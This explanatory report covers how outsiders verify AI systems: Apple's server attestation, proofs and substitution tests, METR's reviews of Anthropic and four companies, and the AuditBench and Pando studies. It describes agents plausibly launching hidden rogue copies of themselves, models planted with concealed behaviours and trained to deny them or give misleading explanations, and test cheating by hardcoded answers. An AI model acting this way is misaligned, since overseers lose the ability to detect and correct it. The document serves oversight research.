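Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that since October 2024 anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to download a release, run it in a simulated server, modify it and send it requests. The simulated server runs demonstration models, so a researcher can learn a lot about how the service handles data but doesn't see the model that answers users. Apple has also released the source code of some important components. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

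Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers used the research tools to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up servers at start-up, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the flaw because it was in Apple's own software, so someone had to study the code.

Source code is only partly useful for verification because Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Without reproducible builds, researchers can match the finished program to the log but can't confirm that the published source produced it.

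Dittmar and colleagues found a case where the live service differed from the published source code. Phones present digital tokens to show that they may use the service. In the published code, the server checks the signature on one of these tokens, but when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the live servers still accepted the token. The check apparently isn't switched on, which shows that reading the source code isn't enough to predict what a live server will do. This didn't allow unauthorized access, because a request still needed a second, valid token. That second token is supposed to work only once, but the researchers used the same one between two and five times.

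### The remaining trust in Apple's hardware

Phones accept a server's statement because Apple vouches for the chip that signed it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, argues that these signed statements, called attestations, give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Mortensen gives the hypothetical example that if Apple had given every chip the same trivial private key, the signatures would prove nothing. Users can't inspect how Apple makes the chips or generates the keys.

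Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. It also pays an independent auditor to examine its controls over preparing and protecting the servers. Apple publishes the auditor's reports every quarter. As of July 2026, the latest covered the 12 months to 30 April. The auditor offers no opinion on Apple's AI services.

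In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the most demanding requests now go to Nvidia-based servers there, and that Apple used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, which makes it harder for one company to fake. Apple still decides which software a phone will accept, so requiring a second vendor protects users against hardware that falsifies an attestation but not against harmful software that Apple has approved.

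Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the machines that host the service. This software should be easier to inspect than most of Apple's own code. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised public research tools for the Google servers and, through its bounty programme, access to live servers in a special research mode, so that researchers would not be limited to simulation.

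Outsiders also have more to inspect than in 2024. Apple's security guide covers image generation, speech and an agent that keeps limited information between requests, according to a revised contents list copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. The agent complicates Apple's original promise to retain nothing after returning an answer.

### What a matching hash leaves open

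In September 2026 Apple began using the service to verify photographs. An iPhone's camera signs its raw image data, and the server checks the signature and turns the data into an ordinary picture. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see the data during this process. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation could prove that the server's program learns nothing from the photographs.

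Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the service with two programs. Both resized a photograph, compressed it and sent it back. The second also shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, ran one step of neural network training on it and secretly saved part of the gradient, the numbers used to adjust the network's weights. Husain and Nguyen put both programs' hashes in the log. For all 27 test photographs, the imitation phone accepted both programs and received identical pictures from them. When they removed the second program's hash from the log, the phone rejected that program, which showed that the check worked.

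The saved numbers amounted to a copy of the small photograph. For a neuron in the network's first layer, training computes one gradient for each pixel's weight and one for the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its total. They are related by

weight gradient = bias gradient × pixel value

so dividing the first by the second gives back the pixel. If the bias gradient is 0.02 and the weight gradient is 0.01, the pixel's value is 0.5. The program needed about 48 kilobytes per photograph, and the recovered pixels differed from the originals only by rounding errors. This exact recovery works for a single photograph and this type of first layer, not for every network.

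Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does anything like this. Their imitation doesn't reproduce Apple's live system, whose restrictions on storage and outgoing data would make this harder to do. A competent reviewer who read the second program would probably notice the extra training step, but the phone can only confirm that the program is on Apple's list. Husain and Nguyen want Apple to state exactly what data the service keeps, and want independent reviewers to check what each program may store or send.

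Even a perfect attestation would not detect any of the three faults in the hypothetical lender's system. The hashes would match if the approved model had the wrong target or contained the contractor's hidden trigger. They would also match if the credit bureau sent monthly incomes, because incoming data isn't part of the software.

Attestation proves which software handled a request, provided the hardware is trustworthy. It doesn't explain why the model gave its answer or show that its objective was sensible. It mainly helps an inspector connect other evidence to the live system. If an interpretability researcher finds the trigger in a copy of the weights, a matching hash from the lender's server would show that the model assessing real applicants contains the same trigger.

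### Committing to a model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was a different version, which Meta's announcement described as an experimental chat version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd, so the earlier votes, though genuine, were a poor guide to the model people could download.

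A developer can prevent this confusion by committing to a model, which means publishing a hash of its weights before the test. Anyone who later downloads the weights can confirm they are the same ones by computing their hash and comparing it with the published one. If the weights are private, the public can't do this, but a regulator who later receives them can.

Companies often store weights with less precision to save memory, which changes the hash even if the model's answers hardly change. A hash mismatch therefore shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt or filters.

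Publishing a hash of a model's weights doesn't prove that a server uses those weights. Attestation can prove it if it covers the weights as well as the code. Apple says its servers protect model files from tampering in the same way as code. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes using similar hardware for safety audits in which both sides have something to keep confidential. An enclave, a protected area of a chip, encrypts its working memory so that the cloud company can't read it. It also signs a report that each participant can check against the chip maker's certificates. Neither side has to take the other's word or rely on a central verification service, but both have to trust the chip maker.

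### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The provider first publishes a hash of its weights. When a user sends a prompt, the provider runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that it knows a set of weights that has the published hash and produces that answer from that prompt. The user's software checks the proof using the hash, the prompt and the answer, without seeing the weights. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the proof also has to cover the random numbers used.

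The difficulty is that producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The provider also has to translate the model's arithmetic into a form that the proof system can handle. The 2025 paper *zkGPT* reported proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. That was about 185 times as fast as one earlier system, but still very slow for a model that normally answers almost at once. In November 2026, Husain and Nguyen wrote that efficient proofs for neural networks still took a lot of computation to construct.

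A provider could reduce the work by proving only a random sample of its answers. It would have to commit to all of them before learning which ones the auditor picked. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for those. Even then, a proof would confirm only that the committed model gave the answer, not that the answer was good.

### Catching a substitute model

Customers who get neither attestation nor proofs can still test a model's answers. Developers and cloud companies sell access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider advertising one model and answering with another, deliberately or by mistake. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, or a modified copy of the advertised one. A useful test should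 rarely flag an honest provider or miss a dishonest one, and it should still work if a provider tries to defeat it, for instance by recognising test prompts and sending them to the advertised model.

Substitution is harder to detect when a provider does it for only some requests. A company might answer one request in ten with a cheaper model, and no single answer would reveal the substitution. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. One important setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into word choice. A high temperature can make the right model look like a different one.

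*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for this. The test measures how improbable each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. If the advertised model did write an answer that seems unusual at one temperature, that answer should seem normal at another, whereas a substitute model produces some answers that remain unusual across temperatures. The test searches for those answers because averaging over all the answers could hide a few suspicious ones.

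The researchers tried the test on 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest services that offered a Qwen or a Gemma model. It wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and less often in the other three.

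These rates are good enough to choose providers for closer examination but not to prove that one is cheating. Suppose an auditor tests 100 providers, five of which use a substitute for a tenth of their requests. At a detection rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent, the auditor would flag three or four of those five and six or seven of the 95 honest providers, so most of the flagged providers would be honest. Repeating the test would remove some false alarms, but not those caused by an honest provider's unusual settings.

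The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model to work out how probable each answer is. Outsiders can download the weights of some models, but not those of Apple's server model or the closed models behind most chatbots. They can instead compare a service's answers over time. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions to Apple's service during tests that ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, and got the same results. They concluded that Apple had not changed the model, although the company had announced a new one in January. Repeating questions is an easy way to notice a large change, but a small or narrowly targeted change might not alter any of the selected answers.

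## METR's reviews inside AI companies

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, has seen far more at Anthropic than customers who test a model through an API, who see only its answers. In October 2025, METR reviewed drafts of one Anthropic report. A year later, it had spent eleven weeks going through the company's internal data, and six of its staff had workspace there.

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of models going back to March 2023, when METR examined GPT-4 and Claude. It tested some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how a company uses its models internally, how fast its research is moving or whether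 it has good reasons for calling a model safe. To learn those things, METR needs outside-the-box access, which means access to the company's documents, data and staff.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the models posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what public readers would miss. METR also said its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review.

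In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. This time METR also had some evidence that didn't come from Anthropic, because it had measured the model's "time horizon" itself. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time.

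The review of May 2026 was much more critical. It examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

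METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated people's answers to such questions are. If all the respondents in a hypothetical survey of only ten randomly chosen employees said that a model can't replace a junior researcher, as many as 26 percent of all employees could still think that it can, at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which readers of the published summary probably couldn't have spotted without the individual answers.

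The other main objection was to Anthropic's argument itself. It addressed whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that only makes human researchers much faster could also bring dangerous systems closer.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The tests are direct evidence, but the lack of public reports is weak support, since a company might keep such a breakthrough quiet.

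The review also led to changes. METR published a second version of its review that anticipated corrections to Anthropic's report, and it expected the corrected public report to follow. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of the model's research ability and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report.

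### The pilot with four companies

In these reviews, Anthropic set the question and METR assessed the answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The question was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. For example, an agent could launch copies of itself on its company's servers and disguise them as an ordinary experiment.

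The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was moving. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents, and sorted the evidence as a detective might:

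- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they try?
- Opportunity: would the companies' safeguards stop them?

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

Nobody could have reached this conclusion from released models alone, because it concerns models and safeguards that the public had no access to. METR could also publish its report without the companies' approval, which it had sometimes been unable to do before. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

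The companies otherwise kept a lot of control. Any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced it, so readers can't tell whether any company withdrew besides the four participants the report names. Each company could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned these redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting details were redacted without mention.

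METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary caution, but METR says in the same passage that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its judgement, including about which redactions to challenge. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks companies by name but has to rely on what they make public, so readers could not learn from either source which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

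### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may produce dangerous abilities faster than it or anyone else can prepare for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw test results for unreleased models and staff surveys.

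METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment. Outsiders who want to plot progress over time have only the later release dates, and no date at all for models that Anthropic never released.

The access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was given the chance. It had less contact with models than in the spring pilot, but far more with the organisation developing them. It didn't need the weights, since they don't record how long a model took to develop or what share of the work AI did.

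### How METR arrived at a doubling

Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

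| Source of uncertainty | Estimated rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Error in each model's score (95 percent confidence interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is the least informative of these ranges, because it takes the method of analysis as given. According to Brinsa, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was almost no acceleration.

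METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The starting period is also a problem, because if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. However, scores from the newest unreleased models, which METR could see only because of its access, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

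METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI would have added about 0.8. METR called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

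In informal Slack polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a much larger speedup than the benchmarks suggest. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the two results needn't conflict. If an experiment takes five days to set up and five days to run, an AI that makes the set-up 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 5.4, so the researcher finishes experiments less than twice as fast. Some of the additional experiments will also be less promising ones that nobody would have bothered to try before.

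The estimate is the best available to the public, but it is stronger evidence that Anthropic has sped up than it is for any particular number. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes development as happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omits that the result is limited to well-specified tasks.

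### The August report in public and in private

METR also read the private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. This access made the largest difference to readers because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal account.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrased this as the work not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, which was 1.97.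 METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly 2 than as less than 2.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how plausible Anthropic thought a higher figure was. The omission matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which readers of the public report had little reason to suspect.

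Anthropic's August statement and METR's later estimate of a doubling could both be true. Anthropic compared its research with what its staff could have done without AI, whereas METR compared progress in late 2026 with progress in an earlier period.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, and could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

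METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power through better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore, in principle, rerun parts of the benchmark analysis, but they can't check why METR gave so much of the credit to AI. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

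Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

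The argument is reasonable for some of this material. Evidence on why research has sped up is likely to include the methods that sped it up, and a company that worries about a race has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep those methods from rivals. But either reason would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a given redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

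Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had described the general problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the methods are sound. A trusted evaluator can tell the public that it found a doubling, but other scientists can't improve on its analysis without the data.

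Anthropic also withdrew part of the investigation midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Of everything METR set out to examine, this division came closest to showing the company's incentives in practice, because a company can say that safety comes first but has limited computing power to allocate. The withdrawal doesn't show that the division was embarrassing. METR could at least disclose the withdrawal, which it couldn't have done if a company had silently left the spring pilot.

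### The terms of staff-like access

On 15 October 2026, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

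Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, explains that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement but followed the older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, and the company could have blocked the review entirely. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

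| METR's work | Company's power to stop publication | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | None over the public report, but a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Non-public information about itself |
| October 2026 review of the section on misalignment | Veto | Any part |
| November 2026 assessment of research speed | METR reports only a right to redact | Any non-public information |
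| Staff-like access | No veto | Certain sensitive findings |

The loss of the veto benefits the public, because a company can no longer suppress a bad result completely. But the November assessment shows that the right to redact still matters a great deal, because a company can accept the publication of every conclusion and still redact most of the evidence readers need to check them.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the information and share their reasoned conclusions, which should narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. AI companies generally present such assessments as a complement to their internal work. Anthropic still writes its own risk reports,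 sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when it crosses one. METR can disagree publicly, but it can't delay a release.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, the consultancy that built the first version of Rotterdam's welfare model. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The November assessment would be hard to repeat, since another team would need Anthropic's permission and much of the same confidential data.

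The arrangement is voluntary. In September Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge to "partner with" an evaluator does not specify what the evaluator may see and publish. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require audits, starting in 2028.

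### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment from Anthropic or other companies for this work, although they let it use their models for free. Donors provide most of its income. METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among them, and earns a small amount from advising the EU's AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose any one company's goodwill, at least financially.

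In most company audits, the audited company hires the auditor and can choose a more agreeable one next time. METR's funding removes that pressure to please the company. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial conditions, but it depends operationally on Anthropic for access, which it can't get elsewhere. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

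Staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Only a few hundred people have the skills that evaluators and developers both want, so such cases will recur, particularly if evaluators share an office with the company.

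### How much assurance the reviews provide

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level | How the auditor works | Confidence it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information and heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited, and about the best of existing practice |
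| AAL-2 | Looks at risks across the company, with wider access and less reliance on the company's statements | Moderate, and a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Has enough access and independent evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | High |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, by methods that should withstand a determined attempt to deceive | Very high, enough for countries to rely on in a treaty |

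METR has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything, so its work fits the scale only roughly. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong at AAL-1 at most, because METR mainly assessed arguments Anthropic had written, using evidence Anthropic chose to share. The May review is the strongest, because METR checked the survey and could compare the report with its own test results. The October review of the misalignment section is the weakest, because it relied on one document and Anthropic could have vetoed it.

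The pilot also belongs at AAL-1, although it looked at risks across whole companies, as an AAL-2 audit would. METR ran its own tests on internal models, but it relied on the companies for information about their safeguards, and the companies could leave the pilot without explanation.

The November assessment comes close to AAL-2 on one question, the speed of research, because METR could compare interviews, internal data and the private report. It falls short as an assessment of the company because it covered only that question, and because Anthropic could refuse requests and withdrew the check on computing power. Staff-like access could support a full AAL-2 assessment if METR can investigate any further questions that arise.

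None of this work approaches AAL-3. METR would have struggled to detect a missing dataset or a carefully chosen set of interviewees. Apple's transparency log at least lets people detect later changes to the list of approved software, but METR has no comparable way to confirm that a company's internal records are complete.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits in the strict sense. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether training has taught the model to game them. More access won't solve this by itself, since the company's own staff face the same difficulty.

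METR now proposes to examine the incidents that developers record internally and to ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer penalises a model each time it catches the model lying, the model may stop lying, or it may stop telling only the lies that the developer can catch. Recorded incidents would fall either way. An evaluator with access to the training records could find out what the developer had penalised, and would then have to test the model for any lying that remained.

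## AuditBench and the search for hidden behaviour

If training has taught a model to conceal a fault, even an evaluator with METR's access may find no record of it. Mechanistic interpretability might help, because a concealed fault should still leave a trace in the weights and activations. Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator who hasn't been told what it is can find it, with and without access to the model's internals.

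### Fourteen planted behaviours

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for this purpose. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

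Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit the behaviour, and this training was more effective for half of them. That makes four types of model, with 14 of each.

The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

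### Success rates

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
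| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In the first, text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. In the second, it writes what the user might say next. In the third, prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there. The helper, another language model, writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once.

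Five of the tools were white-box. Two steered the model's activations and one was a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens reads off what word the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Whether such tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Effect of white-box tools, on average |
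|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less effective | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | More effective | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | More effective | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The white-box tools therefore helped most on the easiest models. But the 58 percent for text completion also comes largely from the document-trained models. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two document-trained types, but in an average of only about 31 percent on the conversation-trained ones. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce similar text when it gets raw text to continue. On the hardest type, no tool of either kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary chat.

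Internal tools helped the investigator find some things that ordinary chat missed. On the easiest type of model, the investigator identified scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. However, it also did so in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 with text completion with a helper. None of the white-box tools helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

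### Evidence the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then wasted. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never used that tool. When it could prefill the model's answer, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

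The investigator also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had never shown, and the investigator spent its time on those confessions. It questioned the model roughly one-third as often when it had transcripts from the automated testing program.

Finally, the investigator failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also misinterpreted black-box evidence, suspecting sycophancy after reading transcripts that plainly described a model growing more and more enthusiastic.

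A more capable investigator would probably close part of this gap. For now, the success rates depend on both the tool and the particular investigator using it, so a poor result for sparse autoencoders doesn't prove that the information was missing.

### Access that a chat window doesn't give

AuditBench uses the term "black-box" for more than most people can do with a chatbot. Public chat products rarely allow any of the three best tools, because they treat whatever a person types as the user's message and the model writes its own answer from the beginning. Text completion requires removing the conversation format. To get the model to write the user's message, an investigator has to insert the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model continue.

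Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of this without knowing any interpretability methods. For a closed model, the company would have to permit it. Doing so would reveal less than handing over the weights, though prefilling can draw out answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. An agreement that promises an auditor "black-box access" should therefore list which of these operations it includes. An auditor without them would probably get a result closer to 35.5 percent than to 58 percent.

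### Truthful, misleading and missing explanations

In AuditBench it can be hard to tell whether a tool revealed something about the model's internals or just got the model to talk about itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) separates the two by controlling what its models say about themselves.

The researchers trained 720 small models, all versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten fields, and each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of them. A model might break the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully. Another third learned to give a false explanation that cites only fields the real rule ignores, for example that the user lacked authorisation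 and had a low trust score. The rest were not trained to explain their rules.

An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions on 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues state a limit on how much any tool could help:

0 ≤ (best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision, for someone who already has the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats, a unit similar to bits. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero, and no tool can improve the prediction by looking inside the model.

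| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
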